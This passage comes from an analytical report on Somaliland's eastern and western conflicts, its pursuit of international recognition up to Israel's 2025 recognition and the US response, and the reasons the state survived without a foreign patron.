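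| Region | Control of main towns, 31 March 2026 | Violent incidents, April 2025 to March 2026 | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sool, with Buhodle | Forces aligned with Mogadishu: Las Anod, Buhodle, Taleex. Somaliland: Oog, Caynabo | 43 | 26 |
| Sanaag | Somaliland: Ceerigaabo, El Afweyn. Autonomous forces favouring a united Somalia: Badhan, Dhahar, Las Qorey | 48 | 54 |
| Awdal | Somaliland: Borama, Lughaya, Zeyla | 64 | 96 |

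Somaliland's army fought SSC forces only about ten times in the east that year. Clan militias accounted for more of the violence, which worsened around Ceerigaabo. According to local reports, dozens of people died there in May 2026 in fighting over grazing land and older grievances. WardheerNews' *Renewed Clan Fighting Erupts in Sanaag as Peace Efforts Continue to Falter* (2026) reports that clans fought again in July.

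The two administrations also kept challenging each other. In September 2026 the North East State said it had detained nearly ten Somaliland-linked personnel and seized three vehicles near Las Anod (WardheerNews' *Northeastern State Says It Detained Somaliland-Linked Forces Near Las Anod* (2026)). In November it accused Somaliland of backing clan militias in Sanaag, but The Rio Times' *Somali State Says Somaliland Backs Militias* (2026) reports that the claim was unverified.

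Somaliland made a small gain on 1 December, when its defence minister went to Yubbe, in eastern Sanaag, which the army had left in 2023, and took in soldiers who had changed sides. Mereja Media's *Somaliland defections* reports more than 100 men and nine vehicles from the North East State. Axadle's *North Western State of Somalia integrates hundreds of local fighters* reports nearly 400 men, some of whom had served Puntland. Neither number is confirmed.

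### Protest and clan war in Awdal

The trouble in Awdal began with the Issa's code of customary law, Xeer Ciise, which UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, listed as part of the world's heritage in December 2024. After celebrations in Djibouti and Ethiopia, the Issa planned a large ceremony in Zeyla for November 2025, according to Geeska's *Awdal and the strategic calculus in the Horn* (2025). The Gadabuursi also claim land around Zeyla, and many of them probably took official approval of the ceremony as support for the Issa.

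The deadly protests in Borama followed in early December. Death tolls differ, but EUAA cites a count of 19 dead and more than 200 injured, which a headline in its notes attributes to Somaliland's authorities. Irro condemned the violence and ordered troops back to their bases, and the government cancelled the ceremony. The Human Rights Centre Somaliland called for an independent investigation into the use of force, according to allAfrica (2026).

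Geeska's *Somaliland’s western fault line* compares Borama with Las Anod. In both places the authorities did not clearly separate soldiers from police, and a protest quickly became an armed confrontation. People in Awdal also complain that they have too few posts in government, parliament and the security forces. Some demonstrators carried the flag of the Awdal State Movement.

Most of the killing in Awdal has been between clans. ACLED attributes 73 of the 96 deaths to clashes between clan militias, and fights involving Issa and Gadabuursi militias caused most of those 73. Nearly 30 people died in February 2026 alone. In November gunmen killed four people at a restaurant in Zeyla, according to Kaab TV, and the government sent more troops. The interior minister admitted that peace agreements between the clans had run into obstacles. Mereja Media's *Awdal clashes* reports that the governor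 of Gabiley accused Djibouti of sending weapons but offered no evidence. The pattern of deaths looks more like a war over land that the government has failed to stop than the Issa rebellion against Somaliland that PISM describes.

### Pressure on journalists

On 30 January 2023, before the shelling began, Somaliland's information ministry ordered journalists to publish nothing about Las Anod that might make the situation worse. The order was vague enough to cover accurate reports of soldiers shooting protesters. The authorities later detained and prosecuted journalists over their coverage. In August 2023 a court sentenced one of them, Bushaaro Ali Mohamed, to a year in prison for "tarnishing the image of state institutions", as African Arguments reports.

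That one conviction shows how far the authorities were willing to go, but not how often they did so. Hivos, a Dutch development organisation, describes harassment of journalists as an established pattern that also limited reporting from Borama. This makes official accounts of both crises harder to check.

### Has Somaliland become an Isaaq project?

Hoehne has argued for years that Somaliland has a "birth-defect", because only the Isaaq, about two-thirds of the population, wholeheartedly wanted independence. The other clans agreed for the sake of peace. In *The Paradox of Progress*, Hoehne and Norman (2026) write that Somaliland has become a "single-clan state". They argue that elections made the problem worse, because the old quotas had guaranteed seats even to clans that opposed the government. Isaaq politicians dominate all the parties, so a change of government now only moves power from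 one group of Isaaq to another. Foreign investment in Berbera and the road to Ethiopia then enriched Isaaq areas.

PISM likewise writes that Somaliland's political system increasingly serves Isaaq interests, and Crisis Group found that most Dhulbahante saw it that way. The state's official history focuses mostly on Isaaq suffering under Barre, which makes it hard for people whose relatives served in his government to feel that the state is theirs.

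The argument about elections is less convincing as an explanation for Las Anod. The Dhulbahante set up their own administration in 1993, when the quotas were new. In New Lines Magazine's *The Fight for Independence Has Drawn Many Somalis From the Diaspora*, a Dhulbahante chief who grew up in Hargeisa recalls joining an anti-government protest there in the 1990s, where the crowd's chant changed from "Down the government" to "Down the Darood", his own clan family. By Hoehne's own account, Somaliland's rule in Las Anod was most stable between 2015 and 2022, long after parties had replaced quotas. A Gadabuursi also held the presidency from 2002 to 2010, mostly under the new system.

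Hoehne's claim that the Isaaq hold more posts than their numbers justify is plausible, but there is no census to test it. The effect of the port money is also uncertain. The gain that evaluators measured from the port expansion was probably too small to greatly change the balance between regions, but people in Sool could still resent seeing foreign money go to Berbera while soldiers patrolled their own streets.

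### The government's reply

Bihi's government said outsiders had caused the war. Bihi blamed "terrorists" on television on 30 January 2023, and officials and their supporters later accused Al-Shabaab, Puntland, the Somali army and Ethiopia's Somali region. Hoehne asks why Al-Shabaab would fight alongside Puntland and the Somali army when both were fighting it elsewhere. The American and European diplomats he spoke to did not believe the accusation, and Crisis Group judged most of the claims overblown.

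The claim about Puntland had some basis. Puntland soldiers went to Las Anod without uniforms, on what Puntland called leave, and the Harti forces' overall commander had been deputy commander of Puntland's army. Money, equipment and fighters came from related clans across Somalia. But the larger Harti units arrived after local fighters had expelled the last of Somaliland's soldiers from the town. Outside help may therefore explain why the Dhulbahante won, but not why they rebelled.

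The warning about Al-Shabaab has gained some support since the war. Horn Tribune's *UN Panel of Experts Report Confirms Al-Shabaab's Expanding Presence in Eastern Somaliland* (2026) cites a UN report from November 2025 on the group's activities in Sool. EUAA reports that the group has used the mountains of northern Sanaag as a stronghold for over a decade and depends on ties with the Warsangeli there. This evidence concerns either the period after Somaliland withdrew or places Somaliland barely governed, and none of it shows that Al-Shabaab started the uprising.

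### Why the elders could not stop the war

In mid-February 2023 senior Isaaq elders travelled to Yagoori, about 60 kilometres from Las Anod, hoping to negotiate as elders had done in the 1990s. They spoke with the Dhulbahante chiefs by phone and on Zoom but never met them in person. The Dhulbahante wanted Somaliland to withdraw its army before talks began, eventually as far as Oog. The Isaaq elders could not order a withdrawal, and their side feared that the army would be unable to return to its positions if the talks failed. Elders from southern Somalia and Ethiopian officers also tried to mediate, but failed.

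Hoehne sees a clash between two kinds of authority, because the Dhulbahante chiefs governed their clan and could make decisions for it, while the Isaaq elders had a president above them. He concludes that Somaliland's hybrid order hardly works anymore in national politics. In 1992 President Tuur had been too weak to turn down a settlement, but Bihi could refuse because he had a paid army and steady customs revenue. The Isaaq elders were also poorly placed to mediate because they came from the clan family that the Dhulbahante accused of dominating them.

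Compromise was even harder because the Dhulbahante did not want Somaliland's government at all, whereas the clans at Sheikh could agree to hand it their ports and airports. The Garhajis had also rejected the government for a time in the 1990s, but they lived in the middle of Somaliland and had few alternatives, while the Dhulbahante had relatives in Puntland and could look to Mogadishu for recognition.

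Hoehne has suggested a referendum in the east, or a new border that leaves the Harti areas in Somalia. Either might prevent another war, but giving up the east would weaken Somaliland's legal claim to its 1960 borders. A line between clans would also be hard to draw in Ceerigaabo and other mixed areas.

Clan peacemaking still works in some disputes. In May 2025 a conference at El Afweyn reconciled the Habar Yunis and the Habar Je'lo. Irro travelled to Ceerigaabo that October for a larger peace conference (Geeska, *Somaliland President heads to Erigavo for peace talks*, 2025), but clans near the town were fighting again by May 2026. The agreements in Awdal have not held either, so rejection of the state cannot be the only reason clan peacemaking fails.

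At Yubbe, Somaliland tried to regain territory through negotiation. Local elders handed over the men and their vehicles, and the chief of a Warsangeli sub-clan joined the ceremony. The defence minister said the government wanted to extend its administration through talks with local clans. Other soldiers, who had defected from the North East State a few days earlier, complained that it had not paid them. If the men at Yubbe defected for the same reason, Somaliland will have to pay them regularly to keep them.

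## Why did no UN member recognise it until 2025, and what has changed since?

Most governments left the question of recognising Somaliland to the African Union, whose members feared encouraging separatists, and in the meantime they could deal with Hargeisa without settling it. These reasons mattered more than the weaknesses in Somaliland's legal case, which is respectable. Israel became the first UN member to recognise Somaliland on 26 December 2025, probably because of Somaliland's position opposite Yemen. By early December 2026, no other UN member was known to have followed.

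### Did Somaliland restore a state or leave one?

Somaliland's government says that Somaliland restored an earlier state in 1991 and therefore did not secede from Somalia. This matters because African governments oppose secession but have accepted the end of voluntary unions. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian gives the example of Senegal and Gambia, which separated without losing recognition. But both countries kept their UN seats during their confederation, while Somaliland never had one.

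The case for recognition begins with Somaliland's five days of independence in June 1960. According to Somaliland Chronicle's *What the State Department’s Somaliland Assessment Actually Says* (2026), which favours recognition, 35 countries sent congratulations, but the United States did not formally recognise the new country. An American government report from July 1960 explained that this was because independence "was to be of such short duration" and would lead straight to union with the south. Somaliland's supporters often somewhat overstate the international response. E-International Relations' *Israel’s Recognition of Somaliland*, an opinion article, claims that 35 states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, gave "full recognition".

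Supporters then argue that there was never a valid union to undo, because the two parliaments passed different Acts of Union and northern voters rejected the joint constitution a year later. *Restoration, Not Secession* (Saxafi Media, 2026) summarises a report by Archbishop Thomas Schirrmacher that centres on "restoration" and gives twelve arguments for recognition.

Somalia answers that the union was valid, and thirty years of shared government support that claim. Northerners sat in the joint parliament, Egal served as prime minister of the whole country, and even the SNM did not make independence its policy until the crowd at Burao demanded it. A court could well decide that such long acceptance made up for any legal defect in the original acts of union.

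Both sides can also appeal to the Cairo Declaration of 1964, in which African governments promised to respect the borders each state had at independence. The declaration does not specify which date applies here. Somaliland claims the border it had on 26 June 1960, and Somalia claims the border the Somali Republic had five days later, which enclosed both territories.

Dissent within the territory it claims is a harder problem for Somaliland. allAfrica carries a Somali argument that the rival administration in the east and opposition in Awdal undermine its claim to speak for the whole of the old protectorate. The point is much stronger for the east than for Awdal, which Somaliland still governs. There is also a tension in Somaliland's position, because its government invokes people's right to choose their own state against Mogadishu but relies on a colonial border to claim Las Anod, regardless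 of whether people there chose it.

### Can recognition itself break the law?

Eran Sthoeger, a lawyer who has advised Somaliland's government, argues that international law neither grants a right to secede nor forbids secession. If a breakaway territory governs itself effectively, other states may accept it as a fact. He lists three situations in which recognition would be illegal:

- the territory does not yet meet the criteria for statehood
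- it owes its existence to an unlawful use of force or a similarly serious breach of international law
- the Security Council has ordered states not to recognise it

Sthoeger thinks none of these applies to Somaliland. Opinio Juris' *Two Distinct Legal Regimes of State Recognition* (2026) also finds that, on its face, Israel's recognition was not premature and did not approve an unlawful situation.

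His main comparison is with Kosovo, which declared independence without Serbia's consent. He counts 121 states that have recognised Kosovo. They include Somalia, Türkiye, Slovenia and Sierra Leone, which all say that recognising Somaliland is illegal. Kosovo also owed much to NATO's bombing of Serbia in 1999, whereas no foreign army created Somaliland.

Sthoeger is less persuasive about the territory. He treats the conflict in the east as a boundary dispute with Puntland, but SSC-Khaatumo had held Las Anod for more than two years when Israel recognised Somaliland. He also cites the 2001 referendum as proof of what the population wants, though much of the east did not take part.

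Alexander Orakhelashvili, a law professor, disputes the reasoning about Kosovo. In *Recognition of Somaliland*, he points out that the International Court of Justice ruled only on Kosovo's declaration of independence, not on whether other states could recognise Kosovo. The rule of territorial integrity binds states, so a separatist movement cannot break it, but in his view a foreign government does when it recognises part of another country as a state. If such recognition were allowed, he says, very little of the rule would remain.

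The lawyers Orakhelashvili and Sthoeger disagree about whether a new state can form on another state's territory against that state's will. Orakhelashvili assumes that Somaliland still legally belongs to Somalia, while Sthoeger assumes that decades of self-government have made it a separate state. Orakhelashvili is consistent, because he also rejects the recognition of Kosovo. Somalia and Türkiye both recognise Kosovo, so they cannot easily use his argument without explaining why Serbia deserved less protection than Somalia.

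### The African Union's mission of 2005

In 2005, after several requests from Hargeisa, the African Union sent five officials to Somaliland, led by Patrick Mazimhaka, the deputy head of its Commission. According to *AU Fact-Finding Mission to Somaliland (30 April to 4 May 2005)*, the officials accepted that the union of 1960 "was never ratified" and had gone badly. They called Somaliland's search for recognition "historically unique and self-justified in African political history". They added that the case should not be linked to "opening a Pandora's box", and asked the African Union to find "a special method" of dealing with it.

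These sentences come from advice that five officials wrote after three working days, and the text did not tell member states to recognise Somaliland. It said that seeking recognition was mainly Somaliland's own responsibility, and it also called for early talks between Hargeisa and Mogadishu. Supporters of recognition have made much of the sentences, and allAfrica published a reply to the African Union's chairperson under the heading "AU disregarding its own verdict". The officials heard "the same" message in Hargeisa, Berbera, Sheikh, Burao and Borama, but they visited no town in Sool or Sanaag, where they would probably have heard a different one.

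President Riyale applied for African Union membership in December 2005. The Unrepresented Nations and Peoples Organization reported in *Somaliland: Application for Membership in African Union* (2006) that the application and the mission's findings were read at the Khartoum summit a few weeks later. Riyale met the Commission's chairperson, Alpha Oumar Konaré, in May 2006, according to Crisis Group's *Somaliland: Time for African Union Leadership* (2006). The African Union discussed Somaliland's status again at its summit at the end of June (Crisis Group's *Dealing with Somaliland*).

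The African Union has still not admitted Somaliland, and it never devised the special method for handling its case. It could leave the application unanswered with few consequences for itself. Acting on it would have meant a quarrel with Somalia, already a member, and with every government that had separatists of its own.

### Why everyone waited

The fear that recognition would set a precedent was reasonable, because separatists in Cameroon, Nigeria, Ethiopia and Senegal could all have cited Somaliland. Somaliland's lawyers reply that most such movements do not claim the borders of a formerly independent state. That difference would limit the precedent in court, but a government fighting a rebellion could not expect the rebels to care about it.

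Western governments deferred to the African Union. In December 2018 Tibor Nagy, then head of the State Department's Africa bureau, said that Somaliland had a legal argument, but that the United States normally consulted the African Union before recognising an African state, and that the African Union cared about keeping Somalia whole. African governments also had little reason to move first, because the first country to recognise Somaliland would bear most of Somalia's anger.

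Outsiders also got most of what they wanted without recognising Somaliland. The European Union and the Emirates trained its security forces, and Ethiopia kept a consulate in Hargeisa. Somaliland's success sometimes worked against it. Nagy, then US ambassador to Ethiopia, has recalled that President Egal offered the United States help against terrorism just after the September 2001 attacks. Nagy had to turn him down because Somaliland was keeping itself so safe that Washington saw no opening for cooperation.

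### Taiwan's office in Hargeisa

Taiwan went further than most of Somaliland's partners in 2020, when the two governments signed a cooperation agreement and opened representative offices in each other's capitals. Such offices can do much of an embassy's work without either side having to recognise the other as a state. Benedict (2026), in *Recognition By Exclusion*, calls the result "a sovereignty without title".

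The arrangement with Taiwan suited both governments, which sit outside the UN. It also won Somaliland friends in the US Congress, where the House committee on competition with China has praised Somaliland for "resisting Chinese influence". But China claims Taiwan and can veto any new member of the UN, and Somaliland's friendship with Taiwan gave Beijing another reason to support Mogadishu. On 15 November 2026, President Hassan Sheikh Mohamud called Taiwan and Israel threats to Somalia's existence at the start of work on a defence university that China is paying for, according to The Rio Times' *Somali Leader Calls Israel, Taiwan Threats* (2026).

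### Why Israel acted

Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, signed a declaration recognising Somaliland "in the spirit of the Abraham Accords", the agreements under which several Arab states opened relations with Israel from 2020. He promised cooperation in farming, health, technology and economic development. Irro said Somaliland would join the accords.

The Houthis are a better explanation for Israel's recognition than these aims, none of which required it to defy most of Africa and the Arab world. The Houthis have fought Israel from Yemen, and Israel's Institute for National Security Studies puts Somaliland 300 to 500 kilometres from their positions, according to Europa Press' *Trump declara que Somalilandia es un país y el Gobierno lo celebra*. JPPI, an Israeli policy institute, thinks the legal case for Somaliland's statehood is sound, but its *Why Somaliland meets the legal test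 for statehood and Palestine does not* says Israel did not act out of moral concern for self-determination in Africa. Sthoeger mentions another theory, that Israel and the Emirates wanted to counter Iranian and Turkish influence in the region.

Mohamud alleged that, in return for Israeli recognition, Somaliland had agreed to take in Palestinians from Gaza, let Israel build a base on the Gulf of Aden and join the Abraham Accords. Only the promise to join the accords is public. Somaliland's foreign ministry denied that resettlement or a base had anything to do with recognition, and called its relations with Israel "purely diplomatic" (JNS's *Somaliland: Israeli recognition not tied to accepting Gazans, IDF base*).

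The suspicion about Gaza had some basis. In March 2025, when news reports named Somaliland as a possible destination for Gazans, a senior official in Hargeisa said his government was open to discussing anything with countries that recognised it. But no evidence of an agreement has emerged. Somaliland's officials have also sounded willing to host a base, though Irro said in late 2026 that no talks had taken place, according to Africanews.

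### The condemnations

On 28 December 2025 the foreign ministers of 22 Muslim, Arab and African states and organisations rejected Israel's decision to recognise Somaliland as a grave violation of international law. The Emirates, Bahrain and Morocco, which had all signed the Abraham Accords, did not join them, and Ethiopia and Kenya were silent.

The Security Council met the next day. Somalia, speaking also for Algeria, Guyana and Sierra Leone, called recognition "an act of aggression". That charge is hard to sustain because recognition is a declaration, not a use of force. China called Somaliland entirely an internal matter for Somalia, while France said only that Somalis should settle their disputes by negotiation, according to the University of Birmingham's *Recognition of Somaliland*.

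The United States defended Israel's right to decide for itself whether to recognise Somaliland and compared the recognition to recent recognitions of Palestine, but said its own policy had not changed. Slovenia, which had recognised Palestine, replied that Palestine was occupied land and not part of any other state. The Council did not order states to withhold recognition.

The African Union's Peace and Security Council demanded that Israel reverse its recognition and referred to the "so-called Republic of Somaliland" (The Media Line's *Somaliland's New Moment*). The condemnation produced unusual unity but no solution that both sides could accept, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *The AU has frozen the Somaliland debate*. The Houthi leader also threatened to attack any Israeli presence in Somaliland, so recognition carried a military risk as well as a diplomatic one.

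### Embassies and lobbying in 2026

Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, visited Hargeisa in early January. In February Irro told Sergie that his country had minerals, oil, gas and "the best beaches in the world", and offered the minerals to President Trump (*Somaliland pitches minerals, strategic location to Trump*, 2026). Israel named Michael Lotem as its first ambassador in April. In June Somaliland opened its embassy in Jerusalem, which most countries do not accept as Israel's capital (ABC Color, *Somalilandia celebra que Trump la considere un país "diferente" e independiente*, 2026). Lotem presented his credentials in early November at a ceremony that included laying the cornerstone of an Israeli embassy.

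The US Congress used a spending law to make the State Department report on possible cooperation with Somaliland. In its report, published on 1 June, the department described Somaliland as a potential partner in protecting shipping and monitoring links between the Houthis and Al-Shabaab, and confirmed that the US military's Africa Command had regular contact with Somaliland's authorities. But it also wrote that the United States recognises Somalia's territorial integrity, "which includes the region of Somaliland" (Saxafi Media's *U.S. Congressional Report Identifies New Opportunities For Engagement With Somaliland*).

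Nagy, by then a private citizen, called the report "pure bureaucratic blah blah", although he had given much the same answer in office. Mohamed Hussein Jama, who chairs the foreign affairs committee of Somaliland's lower house, called it an important opening but said, "It is not recognition, and we should be honest about that." Horn Diplomat reported that Justin Davis, the chargé d'affaires at the US embassy in Mogadishu, met Irro in Hargeisa two days after the report was published. On 1 August Garowe Online reported that the head of Africa Command had said the United States had no plans to recognise Somaliland.

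Trump then told a rally in Ohio on 12 October that Somaliland was "a totally different country" from Somalia and suggested that it change its name. Two days later, hundreds of people celebrated in Hargeisa with American flags, some bearing Trump's face, according to Africanews. Somaliland's government thanked him for acknowledging a sovereign and independent country.

The remark did not amount to recognition. The Supreme Court held in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) that only the president can recognise a foreign state, so Trump had the power, but he announced no decision to use it. A month later Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who supports Somaliland, was still urging the State Department to move towards recognition, and said his support for Trump's nominee as ambassador to Somalia depended on progress (Horn Diplomat).

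On 25 November, Garowe Online's *U.S. Reaffirms Recognition of Somalia’s Sovereignty, Including Somaliland* (2026) reported that the United States had restated its position in a report to Congress. The account closely matches the June report, so it may not reflect a new decision. In mid-November, traders on Kalshi, a prediction market, put the chance of US recognition of Somaliland at 2% before 2027 and 49% before Trump leaves office in January 2029.

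### Should the United States recognise Somaliland?

Supporters of recognition start with Somaliland's location. In September 2026 Steven Cook argued in *Foreign Policy* magazine that recognition would help the United States confront Iran and the Houthis and keep the sea lanes open. Cruz has stressed Somaliland's friendship with Taiwan, as have Smith and Moolenaar (2025), the leaders of two congressional bodies on China, who asked the State Department to reconsider its travel warnings for Somaliland. The America First Policy Institute adds in *Somaliland: A Partner for an America First Africa Approach* that without formal status Somaliland cannot get some international aid and struggles to make formal trade agreements.

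Current US policy also wastes money. American officials visiting Hargeisa must follow the same security rules as in the rest of Somalia, including travelling on non-commercial aircraft, although the city has not had an attack as large as the 2008 bombings since then.

The United States fights Al-Shabaab in cooperation with Somalia's government, and recognising Somaliland would put that cooperation at risk. Recognition would also offend the African Union, which the United States usually consults.

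Hoehne, replying to Cook, warns that recognition against the will of the eastern clans could start another war. He thinks Cook is naive to trust Irro's promise of peaceful dialogue. He also blames earlier American interventions for much of Somalia's disorder, citing the US-backed Ethiopian invasion of December 2006, after which he estimates that Al-Shabaab grew from a few hundred active fighters to several thousand within months.

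That history is only a rough guide, since recognition is not an invasion. Hoehne's warning about the east is stronger, because the United States would have to say which borders it accepted. Accepting the 1960 borders would mean siding with Somaliland's government over land where Somali troops are now stationed. The United States could recognise Somaliland and leave the eastern border to negotiation, but Somaliland's legal case rests on the 1960 line.

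Many of the practical benefits do not require recognition. The United States could open an office in Hargeisa, issue a separate travel warning and promote investment while still regarding Somaliland as part of Somalia. Supporters of recognition can fairly respond that an expensive base or mine would remain legally insecure as long as the United States accepted Somalia's claim to the land.

### What recognition has brought and what it has cost

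Somaliland's clearest gains from Israel's recognition so far are diplomatic: an embassy in Jerusalem, an Israeli ambassador in Hargeisa and more attention in Washington. Recognition by one country is not enough to get Somaliland into the World Bank or the IMF, because other members have a say in admission. DP World began investing at Berbera years earlier, and its investment has nothing to do with Israel.

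Economic and security cooperation with Israel is harder to measure. In November 2026 Somaliland's ambassador there, Mohamed Haji, was still describing minerals, oil and joint work against Iranian-backed groups as opportunities, according to the Palestinian agency Wattan's *صوماليلاند تراهن على اعتراف أميركي باستقلالها* (2026). This suggests large projects had not yet started, although security work could be secret. Israel's recognition has not led other states to recognise Somaliland, but Haji predicted that American recognition would, as it had for Kosovo.

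Irro admitted in his February interview that recognition had a downside, saying "We have more enemies than before". The European Union, Britain, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Turkey all restated their support for Somalia's unity, and the embassy in Jerusalem gives Muslim governments a further grievance. If Saudi Arabia banned livestock imports for political reasons, herders would suffer as much as they did under the earlier bans.

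Many people in Somaliland celebrated the recognition. In Haji's judgement as an ambassador, relations with Israel have broad support. Ayaan Mohamed, a Berbera resident, told The Media Line that she welcomed recognition but did not want Somaliland to become "a geopolitical pawn".

Recognition did not give the government more control over the east. It may have hastened the arrival of Somali troops in Las Anod, though Mogadishu was already building ties there. A commentary carried by allAfrica in December 2026 argues that locally negotiated peace has been Somaliland's strongest claim to legitimacy abroad. If so, Somaliland could lose support after another war in the east or more shootings in Awdal, and an embassy would not make up for that loss.

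## Why did it last without a strong patron?

No foreign army has defended Somaliland since 1991, and its government has paid most of its soldiers and officials from its own taxes. But it has had some outside help. Ethiopia sheltered the SNM before independence, Western donors have paid for clinics and schools, and the Emirates have invested on the coast since 2016.

### Who helped, and when

| Period | Main helpers | What they provided | Would the government have fallen without it? |
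|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–88 | Ethiopia | Bases for the SNM near the border | The SNM might never have won, so there might have been no government |
| 1991–97 | Somalilanders abroad; a few foreign donors | Money for peace conferences, including about $100,000 from donors for Borama | Not for lack of donor money; the diaspora's part is harder to judge |
| About 2000 to 2013 | Western donors, UN agencies and charities | Separate projects worth an estimated $30–43 million in 2002 and $79 million in 2009 | Probably not |
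| From 2014 | Western donors, later joined by the World Bank | Projects that Somaliland's ministries help to choose or run | Probably not, though services would be worse |
| From 2016 | United Arab Emirates | Investment in the port and a road, training for the security forces, and rent-free use of the area by an Emirati base | Probably not |
| From December 2025 | Israel | Recognition and promises of cooperation | No, because it had already lasted 34 years |

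Ethiopia's help mattered most, but Ethiopia withdrew it in April 1988, three years before independence, so it cannot explain why Somaliland lasted afterwards. Balthasar (2012), in *State-Making in Somalia and Somaliland*, describes how the SNM moved its headquarters to the Ethiopian border and began raiding Somalia in early 1982. It started with about 1,200 fighters, who would have struggled to survive for six years inside Barre's Somalia. By one estimate it grew to 50,000, but by other counts only 3,500 to 5,000 were regulars and the rest were clansmen who had joined in.

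The SNM had to rely on its own people even before then. According to *When less was more* (Phillips, 2016), it asked each household for at least one sheep a year and one man to fight. Money from Isaaq emigrants went through financiers in Ethiopia, who kept control of it. SNM commanders therefore had less chance to become business bosses too, as militia leaders in the south did.

According to Balthasar's *The Wars in the North and the Creation of Somaliland*, Somaliland's first president, Tuur, and the UN's envoy, Mohammed Sahnoun, agreed in 1992 on a force of 350 peacekeepers, but Sahnoun resigned before it could deploy and Somalilanders ended the war themselves. Somaliland's isolation was therefore partly an accident, since Tuur had been willing to accept outside help.

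Phillips does not count diaspora money as foreign support, because the donors were Somalilanders. This makes sense if the question is who could give orders, but the money still came from wages earned abroad. The money could also pay for fighting. The Emergencies Unit for Ethiopia wrote in 1996 that Somalis in Djibouti, the Gulf, Europe and North America were part of the struggle that had begun in 1994. It traced the roots of that struggle as far as Mogadishu, Nairobi and the headquarters of the UN operation in Somalia.

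Western aid grew after the wars. The Somaliland Development Fund, which the planning minister negotiated with Britain and Denmark, began work in early 2014. An outside manager held the money and the government applied for it. *Somaliland’s increasing reliance on Western donors* argues that people who are indignant about non-recognition tend to play down how disruptive aid can be. But donors had little to do with keeping order in the countryside. Hills found that the UN Development Programme and others kept calling for a form of community policing suited to rural areas but had not yet introduced one.

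Without any of this help after 1991, Somaliland would probably have been poorer but would still have had a government. Customs duties paid the army before the Emirates came, and Emirati training did not prevent the army's defeat at Las Anod. The most valuable outside help may have come from the Ethiopian and African Union troops who have spent years fighting Al-Shabaab in southern Somalia, although nobody intended this to help Somaliland. Al-Shabaab might otherwise have had more men to send north.

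Other de facto states have depended on outsiders much more directly. Turkish troops have protected Northern Cyprus since 1974, and Russian troops protect Abkhazia and South Ossetia. These governments can survive a bad harvest, an empty treasury or an unpopular leader as long as the troops stay, but they have little control over whether that happens. Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-run territory inside Azerbaijan, collapsed within days in September 2023 when Azerbaijan attacked and neither Armenia nor the Russian peacekeepers fought to save it. Somaliland's government has never had that kind of protection, so its survival has not depended on keeping it.

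### Isolation and mutual dependence

Phillips attributes Somaliland's peace to its political settlement, the lasting distribution of power and resources that keeps rivals from fighting. She argues that isolation shaped this settlement because politicians and merchants had only each other to turn to.

In 1993, President Egal borrowed from eight merchants, six of them from his own clan, the Habar Awal. In return he gave the lenders tax exemptions, which had value only while his government controlled the port at Berbera. The lenders therefore had a reason to keep him in power, and he had a reason to protect their trade.

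The new currency worked in a similar way. Egal borrowed $1.4 million to print it in London, according to Phillips, though another study puts the figure at $5 million. He then withdrew the old Somali shillings from circulation and sold them cheaply to his lenders for hard currency, which he spent on the war for Hargeisa airport. These traders took the old notes to parts of Somalia where people still used them and made a large profit. People there probably paid part of the cost through higher prices.

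In southern Somalia, by contrast, the United States and the UN spent about $4 billion on intervention and peacebuilding. Aid agencies paid armed groups for protection or access, which gave those groups an income that did not depend on local consent. Somalia's later governments also relied on foreign money, which covered about 70% of the budget according to a 2012 report by a former Somali finance official, and just over half by late 2014.

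Foreign money also affected the peace talks. By 2016 outsiders had sponsored at least 17 sets of talks for Somalia. One conference in Nairobi lasted more than two years, until the Kenyan authorities held a farewell party to hint that the delegates should go home. Delegates at Borama also talked for months, but their Gadabuursi hosts were feeding them and would expect the favour back. Outsiders had set no deadlines for elections or a draft constitution, so the delegates could leave a question open until they agreed.

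The settlement excluded many people. According to Phillips, many communities joined the peace conferences, but a few men controlled the finances. Writers on Somaliland have called its people "hostages to peace", because they put up with monopolies for fear of something worse. *Somaliland's authoritarian turn*, which draws on archives and 110 interviews from 2015 to 2021, argues that powerful businesses brought stability but held democracy back. The settlement also required people to accept independence, which shut out much of the east.

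Phillips adds that the leaders often knew one another from school. Sheikh secondary school admitted only 50 boys a year between 1958 and 1989. Her team listed 57 people with great political influence since 1991 and found educational details for 50 of them. Of those 50, 25 had gone to Sheikh. One former pupil said that the school's network worked "like a secondary tribe".

By Phillips's account, every president up to 2013 except Riyale had attended the school at Sheikh. That may only show that educated men got the top jobs, since one of her interviewees recalled just two schools in the north that offered the leaving certificate. Shared schooling also did not stop leaders from fighting, as two of those presidents, Tuur and Egal, ended up on opposite sides in 1994.

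She calls Somaliland a "powerful natural experiment" in building peace without aid. An experiment would need two cases that differed only in the aid they received, but the north also had a different colonial history, a different economy and a rebel movement that had won. Her account of how Egal and the merchants came to need each other is convincing, but it is less clear how much of the difference between north and south it explains.

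### War and a centralising president

Balthasar thinks writers have made Somaliland's history sound too peaceful. In his thesis, he argues that its success depended at least as much on autocratic government and coercion as on elders and reconciliation. He starts from the sociologist Charles Tilly's claim that "war makes states and states make war".

The war against Barre left the north with a dominant armed movement, a council of elders that the movement had organised and a stronger common identity. In Balthasar's view, the elders' talks succeeded partly because no rival group in the north had a good military alternative. Phillips makes a similar point about victory and cites research on civil wars. Roy Licklider found that 43 of 57 civil wars that ended between 1945 and 1993 ended in victory for one side, but his figures, as Phillips gives them, do not show how long peace lasted. Monica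 Duffy Toft's more relevant finding is that wars ending in a ceasefire or a settlement were more than twice as likely to restart as those ending in victory. Somaliland fits this pattern poorly, since the winners were fighting each other within a year.

Balthasar's most controversial claim is that Egal deliberately started wars after 1993 to strengthen his government. One of Balthasar's interviewees says that in 1993 Egal was "a guest" rather than a leader, because he depended on the officers of the Calan Cas faction, who had put him in office. The Garhajis opposed him from outside the government. According to Balthasar, Egal rejected calls for another national conference and sent the officers to take the airport in November 1994. He let them run the war so they would get the blame. Afterwards he gradually dismissed them from the cabinet, gave posts to smaller clans, elders and some of the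 Garhajis, and hired his rivals' fighters as presidential guards.

Balthasar cites estimates that the war killed as many as 4,000 people and drove 180,000 refugees into Ethiopia. Egal's government came out of it with more money and fewer armed rivals, so Balthasar is right that Egal gained from the war. The evidence that he planned it is weaker, because it depends heavily on interviews conducted well over a decade later with politicians and former officials, many of whom had reasons to blame Egal or the officers. Egal could also have taken a risk to enforce the clans' 1992 agreement on the airport and then made the best of the war that followed.

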